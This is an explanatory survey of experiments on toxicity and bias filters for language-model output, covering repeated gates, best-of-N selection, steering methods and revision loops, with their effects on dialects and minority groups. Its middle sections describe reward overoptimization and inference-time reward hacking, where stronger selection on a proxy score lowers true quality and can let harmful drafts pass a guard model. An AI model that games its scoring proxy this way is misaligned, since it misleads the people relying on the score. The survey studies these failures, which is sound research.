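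These studies did not test toxicity, but a harmful text that one toxicity classifier has missed is probably also harder than average for the next one to catch. The more a second gate resembles the first, the fewer additional harmless texts it stops by mistake. An exact copy that always gives the same text the same score would stop nothing that the first had passed.

### How a small gap between groups grows

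Suppose 10 percent of harmless texts are by or about one group. The gate stops 10 percent of that group's harmless texts and 5 percent of everyone else's. One round barely changes the mix, since the group's share falls from 10 to 9.5 percent. After ten independent rounds, 0.90^10 (35 percent) of the group's texts remain, against 0.95^10 (60 percent) of the others. The group's share is then

0.10 × 0.349 / (0.10 × 0.349 + 0.90 × 0.599) = 0.061

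or about 6 percent. An audit of any single round would find pass rates of 90 and 95 percent, a gap that is easy to dismiss.

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Kitchen and colleagues, 2017) proves the general rule for hiring, where a company first chooses whom to interview and then whom to employ. The ratio between two groups' pass rates for the whole process is the product of the ratios at each stage. The rule requires the company to measure both stages' ratios among people qualified for the job, which is a problem when the interview stage selects for something else, such as a polished CV. A repeated toxicity gate avoids this problem because every round is supposed to apply the same criterion.

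The rule also requires measuring each later ratio among the texts that survived the earlier rounds. If a classifier stops texts for containing certain dialect words and the survivors don't contain them, later rounds have less to stop and the group's share levels off. If every round repeats the first round's verdicts exactly, the share stays at 9.5 percent. A drop to 6 percent is more plausible when each round brings new text, as when a developer repeatedly retrains a model on its own filtered output. In a loop that rewrites stopped texts, the number of texts may stay the same, but the rewrites may drop the dialect or the mention of the group.

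Best-of-N can shrink a group's share much faster than a threshold does. Suppose all drafts are equally harmless, but one in ten is in a dialect that the classifier scores 0.01 more toxic than otherwise identical text. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would rarely treat dialect text differently. But best-of-4 would release dialect text only when all four drafts were in the dialect, which happens once in 10,000 times.

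Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, analyse processes like this one, in which a later stage compares the remaining candidates. Their example is a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. They show that such a process can be arbitrarily unfair even with only two stages, each fair on its own.

### How a topic can disappear while the loss stays low

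Developers often check whether filtering has damaged a language model by measuring its loss on ordinary text. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Welbl and colleagues prove that this measure can miss even extreme bias in a filter.

They consider a loop that draws a text x from the model and accepts it with probability c(x), drawing again until it accepts one. The filter may treat some texts much worse than others, but it accepts every text with at least some small probability ε. If the unfiltered model produces x with probability p(x), the filtered model produces it with probability

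q(x) = p(x) × c(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance probability over everything the model writes. Z cannot exceed 1, so dividing by it cannot make q(x) smaller. And c(x) is at least ε. It follows that

q(x) ≥ ε × p(x)

Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives the bound:

−(1/n) ln q(x) ≤ −(1/n) ln p(x) − (1/n) ln ε

The loss per token on any text therefore rises by at most −(1/n) ln ε. The inequality in the published algorithm is reversed for a toxicity score, since the algorithm always accepts texts that score above the threshold. This does not affect the proof, which uses only the minimum acceptance probability.

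For ε = 0.01 and a text of 100 tokens, the bound is 4.605/100, or 0.046. The unfiltered model in the paper had a loss of 2.40, so the loss would rise by at most about 2 percent. Suppose a tenth of the model's texts concern one topic, and the filter accepts 1 percent of those texts and all others. The topic's share of the output falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, but the loss on texts about the topic rises by only 0.045 per token. The average loss over all texts rises by about 0.004, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

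The rise is small because the filter acts once on each text, while the loss averages that single penalty over all the tokens. The filtered model seldom starts a text on the topic, but once a text is clearly about the topic, the model predicts the rest about as well as before. Making the filter stricter hardly changes the result. If ε were one in 100 million, the topic would almost never appear, but the bound would still be only 0.18.

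The idea comes from research on image generators. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a model that produces noise 99 percent of the time and samples from a good model the rest of the time. Its log-likelihood, which corresponds to the loss before averaging, is at most ln 100, or about 4.61, lower than the good model's. The log-likelihoods of real models can differ by thousands, even for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

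A large rise in loss on texts about one group is thus good evidence of damage, but a small rise doesn't rule damage out. Counting how often that group comes up in the model's own output would show the drop in coverage directly.

### Selection pressure on an imperfect score

A classifier's score reflects partly how harmful a draft is and partly the classifier's error. Picking the best-scoring draft therefore favours both harmless drafts and those whose harm the classifier underestimates, such as an insult in unusual words. The more drafts the filter chooses from, the more the classifier is likely to have underestimated the harm in the chosen one.

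Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which true quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution:

expected true gain = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If true quality and scoring error have equal variance, a draft that scores 2 points better than average is, on average, only 1 point better in true quality. In this case more selection always helps, but true quality improves less than the score does. True quality can fall only if the errors behave differently, for example if a few bad texts receive extremely good scores.

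To compare degrees of selection, researchers measure how far it moves the output away from what the generator would write unaided. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each text, it takes the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made that text, and it averages these logarithms over the texts that the loop selects. For best-of-N it is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N

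The derivation assigns each text a percentile u by its score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draft is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of N drafts has density N × u^(N−1), so selection multiplies the probability of a text at percentile u by this factor. The logarithm of the factor is ln N + (N − 1) ln u. For the best of N drafts, ln u averages −1/N, which gives the formula.

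The divergence is at most 0.64 for N = 4, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Researchers long treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a model can write just two texts, each half the time, best-of-N can at most choose the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the same draft is unlikely to appear twice, as with most long texts.

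A threshold gate shifts the output much less. If it passes 93.5 percent of the drafts for a prompt, as the first gate in the table does, resampling until one passes produces a KL divergence of ln(1/0.935), or 0.07, from the original distribution, however many attempts the loop allows. Neither figure applies to critique-and-revise, because each new draft there depends on the score of the last.

Gao and colleagues measured how response quality changes as selection pressure increases. In place of human judgement, they used a large reward model, which predicts which responses people prefer. They trained smaller "proxy" models on its labels for pairs of responses, then selected responses by the proxy's score and checked them with the large model. For best-of-N, the true score, as given by the large model, followed the curve d × (α − β × d), where d is the square root of the divergence and α and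 β are constants fitted to the data. The true score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls, although the proxy's score keeps improving. The team chose this curve from results with N up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it with N up to 60,000.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, true quality under best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows. If human ratings have begun to fall, an operator can therefore expect them to keep falling at larger N.

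How much selection a proxy can bear depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that the best achievable true gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the divergence that the operator allows. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, and about the rest the proxy has no information in their model. Choosing the best of 2M normally distributed values gives a gain that grows only as the square root of the logarithm of M. In tests with M from 600 to 300,000 and N up to 8,192, this form explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak true score. The practical consequence is discouraging, since ten times as much data, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the theoretical ceiling by only about a tenth.

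Both experiments used general preference scores, so they don't show at which N a toxicity classifier would start to do damage. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a loop closer to a real safety gate. A guard model removes the drafts it labels unsafe, and a reward model then picks the best of the rest. The guard misses a few harmful drafts, and if the reward model tends to give those its highest scores, a larger N makes one of them more likely to win. Suppose 1 percent of all drafts are harmful, pass the guard and outscore every safe draft. The loop then releases a harmful text 1 percent of the time with one draft and 63 percent of the time with 100.

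Wachi and colleagues tested this on 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, using Llama Guard 3 as the filter and a separate classifier to judge the results. With one reward model, the share of released responses that were harmful rose from 9.1 percent at N = 1 to 13.4 percent at N = 256. With another, it fell to 6.8 percent. The drafts and the filter's decisions were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the ranking. An operator who adds a quality score after a safety gate has to test the two together, because the gate's error rate alone is not enough to predict whether the harmful share will rise or fall.

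### Why distributional bias escapes a gate that checks one text at a time

A generator that makes 95 percent of its surgeons male and one that makes half of them male can both produce the sentence "The surgeon washed his hands." The gate receives the same words from either generator, so it has no basis for treating the sentence differently.

If the gate passes sentences about men and women equally often, the skewed generator's output stays 95 percent male. To even it out, the gate would have to pass only one in 19 of the sentences about men, which would reject 90 percent of all drafts. The same gate on the balanced generator would make 95 percent of the surgeons female. No fixed rule for judging single texts produces balanced output from both generators, and choosing the right rule requires knowing the generator's skew beforehand.

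Rules against stereotypes leave the same gap. The paper on DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), points out that a model could obey a rule never to say that women make bad scientists and still rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. It also says that reducing harms visible in single texts, such as toxicity, can worsen biases across many texts. The shrinking group share described above is one way this can happen.

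Finding such a bias requires comparing many outputs. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) recommends measuring harms like slurs by the rate of harmful outputs, and distributional harm by comparing groups, for example on average sentiment. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) cites a study that used 1,000 samples per group and found that language models wrote negative text more often about accountants than about bakers. With 1,000 texts, an estimate of the share of surgeons who are male has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

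A loop could keep such counts as it runs and adjust which outputs it passes. But someone has to decide which groups to count and what the right proportions are, and developers may not think of every group. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* partly addresses this by having a language model propose the groups, then comparing the average classifier score of the outputs about each one. If the classifier itself scores some groups' harmless text as more toxic, the comparison will mix the classifier's bias with the generator's.

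## Experiments with toxicity filters during generation

Most experiments on filtering during generation use RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. They took 100,000 sentences from a web corpus, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt. Prompts that score 0.5 or more count as toxic. The model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores them.

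Besides expected maximum toxicity, researchers usually report the probability of toxicity, which is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. For GPT-2, this probability was 0.48 on non-toxic prompts and 0.88 on toxic ones. If all non-toxic prompts carried the same risk, a rate of 2.6 percent per continuation would be enough to produce the 0.48 figure, so it doesn't mean that half of GPT-2's text is toxic.

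Gehman and colleagues also found that banning a list of swearwords and slurs reduced GPT-2's probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.43, while further training on non-toxic web documents reduced it to 0.23. To check Perspective, they labelled 100 GPT-2 outputs. Their labels matched Perspective's 80 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for web documents written by people.

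### Choosing among four drafts

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues tested a simple output filter on a 1.4-billion-parameter generator they had trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. For each continuation, the generator drew up to four samples, one at a time, and a BERT classifier scored each for toxicity. The filter released the first sample that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring sample if none did. The team evaluated the results with Perspective, a different model from the filter, though both had been trained on online comments that people had rated for toxicity.

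The table gives the probability of toxicity over 25 released continuations.

| Setup | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| No filter | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Output filter, up to four drafts | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Filtered training data | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The strictest training filter, shown here, removed every document that Perspective scored above 0.05, leaving 22 percent of the original data. Drawing up to three extra drafts reduced toxicity more than discarding the other 78 percent. The output filter did less well on toxic prompts, probably because the loop still released a draft when all four were toxic. The results were similar when the generator wrote up to 100 tokens.

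Welbl and colleagues then asked people whether the continuations added to the toxicity of the prompt. For each setup, at least three of 49 raters judged each of 300 continuations. Filtering lowered the average human toxicity rating, broadly in line with Perspective's scores, so the improvement was not just an artefact of measuring toxicity with a classifier.

However, Perspective's high scores became much less reliable as the filtering got stronger. Raters found far fewer toxic texts among continuations scoring above 0.75 than the scores implied, and after strong filtering most of these texts were false positives, as expected when toxic text becomes rarer. The generator with both filters produced a description of a Belgian-style ale that scored 0.90 and an advertisement for a music app called "Idiot B+" that scored 0.81. There is little evidence about the strongest combination, which added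 a third method, because only three texts in the highest score band were left to rate.

The raters saw almost no change in quality. They rated 98 percent of texts comprehensible both with and without the output filter. With the filter, the share that matched the prompt in topic and style rose from 92 to 93 percent, and the share that was grammatical fell from 98 to 97 percent. The scores were so close to the maximum that this test could have missed a subtle decline, but it shows that choosing among four drafts did not produce obviously broken text.

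### Filtering the training data has other costs

Filtering the training data made the generator worse at predicting text. With the strictest filter, its loss was about the same as that of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of how well a model uses long passages of context, fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent. The loss rose by 7 percent on the documents that Perspective scored as least toxic and by 34 percent on the most toxic. A developer may want the model to be bad at predicting insults, but the 7 percent increase shows that it also became worse at predicting ordinary text.

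Filtering increased the loss more on text about or by some groups than others. Before filtering, the loss was nearly the same on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but it rose more for the women after filtering. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterward. The loss also rose more on tweets in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, than on tweets in white-aligned English. These two labels are approximate because a statistical model assigned them.

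The output filter appeared to affect the groups much more evenly, but the evidence for this is weak. The team estimated that choosing the best of four drafts raised the loss by at most 0.09 to 0.13 per token across six groups of Wikipedia sentences, but loss per token can stay low even when a filter nearly eliminates a topic.

The study's best-known figure also concerns filtered training data. Among the continuations that scored above 0.5, the share that mentioned the word "gay" was 4.1 percent for the unfiltered generator and 30.2 percent for the one trained on the most strictly filtered data. Filtering probably removed most of the openly abusive text, leaving a larger proportion of texts that Perspective scored highly because of the word itself, so the increase doesn't mean that the second generator wrote about gay people more often. As a rough check, one of the researchers inspected 50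 high-scoring continuations and judged 32 percent to be false positives, 34 percent toxic and 34 percent unclear.

Perspective also exaggerated a difference between dialects. When the prompts were tweets, the generator trained on filtered data had a probability of toxicity of 0.22 for African American English and 0.14 for white-aligned English. Human raters gave its continuations similar average toxicity scores, 0.02 for the former and 0.04 for the latter, though they rated only 100 samples of each.

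### How detoxification affected dialect and mentions of minorities

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, compared four methods on GPT-2 medium:

- **Further training:** the team continued training the generator on non-toxic comments, a method known as domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT).
- **PPLM (plug and play language models):** a small classifier reads the generator's internal state, and the program repeatedly adjusts that state to lower the predicted toxicity. In Gehman and colleagues' tests this took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.
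- **GeDi:** a second, smaller language model changes the probabilities of the generator's next tokens.
- **Output filtering:** best-of-10, with a toxicity classifier choosing the continuation.

For the first test, the team measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The test texts were non-toxic tweets in AAE, their equivalents in white-aligned English, and 1,000 non-toxic tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

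Perplexity rose on all three sets, but it rose more on AAE and on tweets that mentioned minorities than on white-aligned English. With PPLM, it increased by a factor of 2.1 on white-aligned English and 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Stronger settings widened the gap. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English, and in an extreme case, with GeDi at a high strength, the ratio approached 400. GeDi's default strength made perplexity almost infinite, so the main comparison used one-hundredth of it.

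Xu and colleagues left output filtering out of this test because it doesn't change the generator's own predictions. Filtering does change which texts the system releases, so the test doesn't show whether the filter is fair. The study's only evidence on filtering comes from the second test, in which crowdworkers compared continuations.

The team cut 50 tweets in each dialect in half and had every system write 30 more tokens. For each prompt, three crowdworkers compared a continuation from plain GPT-2 with one from a detoxified version. They rated the detoxified versions less toxic overall, but also less fluent, except for DAPT. Quality was consistently lower when the prompt was in AAE, and every method was more likely to change the subject.

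One pair of prompts tells the same story in both dialects, about someone who confronts a man for disrespecting a woman and mentions being a virgin. The output filter chose a continuation about the confrontation for the white-aligned version, but for the AAE version it chose one that began "in heaven and wanted to be with him", apparently treating "Virgin" as a religious term. The AAE prompt contained a spelling of a racial slur where the other had "guy", so in this example the filter may have been reacting to the slur rather than to the grammar of AAE.

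Xu and colleagues blame spurious correlations in the data used to train toxicity classifiers. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mislabel it as toxic, and many toxic comments are aimed at minorities, so words for those groups appear disproportionately often in toxic examples. A classifier can then learn to treat the dialect or a group's name as a sign of toxicity. This explanation fits the finding that all four methods had similar problems, since all of them used the same labelled comments. But the team did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels, so their results don't show how much of the damage the labels caused. Some of the general loss of quality probably came from training on news comments and testing on tweets.

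The two 2021 studies differ on whether output filtering harms fluency. Xu and colleagues' filter chose the best of ten drafts, while Welbl and colleagues' stopped at the first one that passed and never drew more than four. Best-of-10 can move the output more than twice as far from what the generator would normally write (a maximum KL divergence of 1.40, compared with 0.64). Side-by-side comparisons also reveal small differences better than ratings of one text at a time. Neither study varied these factors separately, so it is unclear why their results differ.

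### DExperts and its replication

DExperts (decoding-time experts) is a steering method from 2021 that uses two extra language models. The expert is fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and the anti-expert on toxic ones. For every possible next token, the program calculates

adjusted probability ∝ base probability × (expert probability / anti-expert probability)^α

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The constant α sets the strength. If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the anti-expert gives it 0.08, an α of 1.5 cuts the token's weight to an eighth. No gate ever rejects a finished text, but like a gate, the method depends on what its models learned to treat as toxic.

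*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Small and the original expert and anti-expert, generating one continuation per prompt. None of the continuations generated with DExperts scored 0.5 or more on Perspective, compared with 4.2 percent of those generated without it.

Surana and colleagues then tried prompts from ToxiGen, which are meant to elicit implicit hate such as politely worded stereotypes, and 1.5 percent of the continuations scored 0.5 or more. They conclude that DExperts is less robust against implicit hate, but they don't report a result for plain GPT-2 on these prompts, so the size of the reduction is unknown. The true failure rate could also be much higher than 1.5 percent, because they scored the continuations only with Perspective, which they acknowledge may have trouble recognising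 implicit hate.

In a replication, DExperts increased the time per continuation from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. The original paper, *DExperts* (2021), reported only two to three times the usual generation time, about what running three models of similar size should take. The tenfold increase may therefore be due more to the replication's software or hardware than to the method.

On the ToxiGen prompts, the average time rose to 3.2 seconds. Surana and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the prompts. A simpler explanation is that they allowed 30 new tokens instead of 20. DExperts performs the same calculation for every token, so continuations that are 50 percent longer should take about 3.0 seconds.

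Other tests of DExperts gave very different results. *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct* (Welleck, Lu and colleagues, 2022) includes it in a comparison on non-toxic prompts. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) tests it on 1,199 especially difficult prompts. The last column gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, before and after DExperts was added.

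| Test | Generator | Continuations per prompt | Toxic at least once |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Surana and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 1 | 4.2% → 0% |
| Welleck and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | 25 | 52.0% → 12.8% |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | GPT-2 Large | 3 | 63.9% → 56.2% |

A result of zero is easier to reach with one continuation per prompt than with 25. The small effect in the last row is probably due to the low temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. Saglam and Kalogerias set it to 0.1, so the generator nearly always picked its most likely token, and a moderate change in probabilities seldom changed the choice. They give this explanation for a similar method, SASA, and it plausibly applies to DExperts too. GeDi still reduced the toxic share to 25.0 percent in their test, but perplexity rose from 4.13 to 7.46.

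PPLM's results vary just as much. Welbl and colleagues found that PPLM reduced the probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.25, but Welleck and colleagues found a reduction only from 0.520 to 0.518. Gehman and colleagues reported a probability of 0.17 with PPLM, but they drew only ten continuations per prompt with PPLM and 25 with plain GPT-2, which gave PPLM fewer chances to produce toxic text.

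*UniDetox* (2025) tested DExperts on three models with about 7 billion parameters and found that it performed poorly on OPT-6.7B and better on Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B. A steering method may not work as well on a new generator, or at a new temperature, as it did in a published test.

### Loops that keep revising until the score falls

Welleck and colleagues built a loop that revises a draft instead of controlling which tokens the model picks. They trained a second model, the corrector, on pairs of similar texts in which one had a better Perspective score. The corrector then rewrote each continuation up to three times. The probability of toxicity fell from 0.520 to 0.026, while perplexity rose only from 11.31 to 11.81. The text became slightly less varied, as the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.85 to 0.80. The same corrector reduced GPT-3's probability of toxicity from 0.182 to 0.025.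 The researchers used Perspective both to train the corrector and to evaluate it, so these figures may overstate the improvement.

Saglam and Kalogerias' own method, TIDE, changes the generator's input. A language model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. TIDE works as follows:

1. The generator continues the prompt, and Perspective scores the result.
2. The program makes several copies of the embeddings with small random changes, generates a continuation from each, and scores them all.
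3. From the differences in score, it estimates which changes reduce toxicity and moves the embeddings in that direction.
4. It generates again and stops when the score falls below 0.5, or after ten rounds.

The changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the original words.

The loop worked on newer models, including Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2-2B, which are small open models without safety training. On AttaQ, a set of 1,402 prompts, the share of prompts for which Llama produced a toxic continuation fell from 10.1 to 0.1 percent, while perplexity rose only from 3.11 to 3.20. On the difficult RealToxicityPrompts, Llama needed an average of about three rounds and nine seconds per prompt, though half of the prompts took 3.25 seconds or less.

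TIDE's near-zero toxicity rates are partly built in, because its loop stops only when the text passes Perspective, which is also the evaluator. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore rescored the texts with Detoxify and compared them with those of RAD, a method that uses a separate reward model to choose tokens. On GPT-2 Large, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation, as scored by Perspective, was 0.3 percent for TIDE and 12.0 percent for RAD. TIDE's average maximum score was also clearly lower than RAD's on Perspective (0.156 compared with 0.209), but only slightly lower on Detoxify (0.114 compared with 0.121). Most of its advantage on GPT-2 Large therefore seems to depend on which classifier scores the text. On Qwen3-4B, TIDE kept a clear lead on Detoxify, at 0.091 compared with 0.237.

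RAD can also filter too strongly. With Llama on AttaQ, the strongest setting brought the toxicity rate to zero but raised perplexity from 3.11 to 19.88. A moderate setting reduced the toxicity rate from 10.1 to 3.0 percent and raised perplexity only to 3.35.

### What researchers have retested on newer models

Chatbots now have safety training, so a filter has less toxic text to catch on ordinary prompts. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, without any output filter. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability was 20.3 percent for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 2.6 percent for the instruction-tuned version. On toxic prompts, it was 98.8 and 62.8 percent. The paper defines this measure loosely, so the difference between versions is more informative than the exact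 values. Safety training has not removed the problem. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) found that instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models gave toxic responses to 34 to 40 percent of ToxiGen prompts.

Instruction-tuned models produce fewer toxic drafts on ordinary prompts, so a filter will have lower precision there. This makes the 2021 findings about false positives and minorities more important, but researchers have retested them less than the main findings about reduced toxicity.

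| Finding from 2021 | Tests on newer models |
|---|---|
| Filtering or steering greatly reduces toxicity scores | Retested, and holds for several methods, though DExperts varies widely |
| Toxic prompts remain difficult | Retested without a filter, and still true of instruction-tuned models |
| Output filtering barely affects fluency | Partly retested, using perplexity instead of human ratings and different methods |
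| People also find the filtered text less toxic | Not retested by Surana and colleagues or Saglam and Kalogerias, who used only automatic scores |
| Most high scores after strong filtering are false positives | Not retested in either study |
| Detoxification does more damage to AAE and mentions of minorities | Not retested with a filter, only in related tests of dialect |

De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) ran the closest recent counterpart to Xu and colleagues' completion test in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini 100 excerpts from recorded conversations between AAE speakers and asked for the next turn. All the models used less AAE than the human speakers. Gemini with reasoning switched on was the best at recognising AAE grammar but used it the least. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American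 Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models underuse the dialect's grammar.

Neither result shows that filtering is responsible. De Timmerman and colleagues point to how the models' training data represents dialects, and they did not compare each model with and without a filter. It is also unclear how much AAE a chatbot should use. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in which AAE speakers rated chatbots lower the more AAE features the chatbots used. Staying on topic and understanding the speaker, which Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers partly judged, are probably better goals than imitating the speaker's dialect.

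*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, with its safeguards removed, gave answers to AAE questions that scored 11 percent higher for readability than the standard version's. The paper treats simpler answers to AAE speakers as a form of bias and concludes that removing the safeguards makes it worse. This would conflict with the 2021 pattern, but readability is a narrow measure, and safety training is not the same as an output filter. A direct retest would run a current chatbot on matched AAE and white-aligned prompts, with the filter on and off, and have AAE speakers compare the replies.

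## Experiments with bias gates and repeated revision

The experiments on bias filters are smaller than those on toxicity filters, and language models did most of the rating. Three systems cover the main designs: one checks every word, one ranks unfinished responses every 128 tokens, and one rewrites whole sentences.

### Checking every word

Ur Raheem compared three ways to intervene when a generator picks a biased word. In the simpler test, the generator filled one blank in each of 100 English and 100 Urdu sentences, which covered eight kinds of bias. GPT-4o-mini scored fairness and fluency, and the program combined the scores into a weighted average.

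- **Best-of-N:** the generator proposes eight words, and the program keeps the one with the highest combined score.
- **Critique-and-revise:** the generator proposes one word. If its fairness score is below 0.8, the judge explains what is wrong and the generator tries again, up to five times. The program returns the best-scoring word.
- **Self-audit:** the generator checks its own word against eight written principles, such as not reinforcing gender stereotypes. If it finds a violation, it proposes a replacement, up to four times.

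The table gives the English results. The first number in each cell is fairness and the second is fluency.

| Generator | No filter | Best-of-8 | Critique-and-revise | Self-audit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 / 0.95 | 0.57 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.76 / 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.94 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.57 / 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.53 / 0.93 | 0.51 / 0.94 | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.99 |
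| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.53 / 0.84 | 0.51 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.97 | 0.65 / 0.97 |

Critique-and-revise had the highest fairness score for every generator, with no loss of fluency. In Urdu it raised fairness by 0.25 to 0.30, and Qwen's fluency rose from 0.54 to 0.91. GPT-4o-mini writes much better Urdu than Qwen, so its critiques may have improved word choice in general as well as fairness.

Ur Raheem attributes the poor results of best-of-N to small models proposing nearly the same word eight times. This explains why choosing among the candidates didn't help, but not why Llama's scores fell on both measures. If the original word was among the eight and the judge always gave it the same score, the program could never have chosen a word with a lower combined score than the original. So either the original word was sometimes missing from the eight candidates, or the judge scored the same word differently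 on different calls.

The paper presents self-audit as an option for developers who can't call a judge during generation. But the published algorithm accepts a replacement only if the judge scores it higher than the old word, so the experiment doesn't show how well self-audit works without a judge.

### From single words to passages

In the harder test, each generator wrote 20 words after each of ten English openings, and the loop checked every word before the generator wrote the next. Best-of-N now had three candidates per word, and the other two schemes allowed two revisions. The judge then scored the whole passage.

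In the passage about the new lead surgeon, critique-and-revise changed GPT-4o-mini's "him" to "her", which raised the fairness score from 0.30 to 1.00 and the fluency score from 0.70 to 0.90. The final best-of-3 output still used "him".

The pronoun "her" in the surgeon passage strongly affects the overall result, whether or not it is the fair answer. Critique-and-revise raised GPT-4o-mini's average fairness over the ten passages by 0.18, from 0.46 to about 0.64, and self-audit did about as well. The surgeon passage improved by 0.70, which added 0.07 to the average, more than a third of the gain from critique-and-revise.

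Both schemes brought the gender passages to a perfect 1.00, but passages about disability and religion improved much less. Some of these openings are hard to continue fairly. In one, airline passengers notice a bearded man reading a book in Arabic script, and the text ends with "several of them began to". A realistic continuation would probably make them nervous, and a judge may score it as biased even though it describes the passengers' prejudice without endorsing it.

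GPT-4o-mini's fluency stayed above 0.78 under critique-and-revise and self-audit, but the small models became incoherent. Llama's fluency fell as low as 0.14 with best-of-N. Ur Raheem suggests that writing one word at a time keeps a small model from planning its sentence, and that the filter narrows its options further. He recommends checking whole sentences or paragraphs instead.

Most words carry no bias, so Ur Raheem also tried a gate to save computation. The generator first answers yes or no to whether the next word could reinforce a stereotype, and the full scheme runs only after a yes. The answer was yes for 6.5 percent of words with Qwen, 13 percent with GPT-4o-mini, 19.5 percent with Llama and 95.5 percent with Gemma. Gemma seems to have flagged any word that could be biased in some context.

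The paper calls the gate well calibrated for Qwen and GPT-4o-mini, but nobody labelled which words were biased. A gate that rarely fires may therefore be missing bias.

The gate increased the total number of model calls for critique-and-revise, the best scheme, from 2.23 to 2.72 per word. Without the gate, the scheme needed only 1.08 generator calls and 1.15 judge calls per word, because most words passed the first check. With it, the scheme used 2.21 generator calls and 0.51 judge calls, so the gate saves money only if a judge call costs at least 1.8 times as much as a generator call. Fairness scores also improved less with the gate.

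### Ranking unfinished responses every 128 tokens

A filter that checks longer stretches interrupts the writing less often. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFilter*, keep several versions of a response going and regularly drop those that score worst for fairness:

1. The generator writes several versions of the first 128 tokens.
2. A reward model scores each version for fairness, and the program keeps the best four.
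3. The generator extends the survivors by another 128 tokens, with more than one continuation for each, and the program again keeps the best four.
4. At 512 tokens, the program releases the version with the highest score.

The paper describes the dropped versions as failing a fairness check, but the algorithm has no minimum score. If every version is biased, the least biased ones continue.

To train the reward model, the team collected 30,000 responses from five language models and had GPT-4 score each for bias from 0 to 99. They paired the most and least biased responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 scored both again. They kept pairs that still differed by at least 15 points and had people verify them, which left 4,195 pairs. They then trained a copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to make the less biased response in each pair more probable.

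The fairness score comes from comparing this trained copy with the original. For each token, the program calculates

ln(probability under the trained copy / probability under the original)

A token that is twice as likely under the trained copy scores ln 2, or 0.69. The program divides each token's score by the token's position in the response and adds up the results. The first 128 tokens therefore count about 19 times as much as the last 128 of a full-length response, so a fair opening can outweigh a stereotype near the end.

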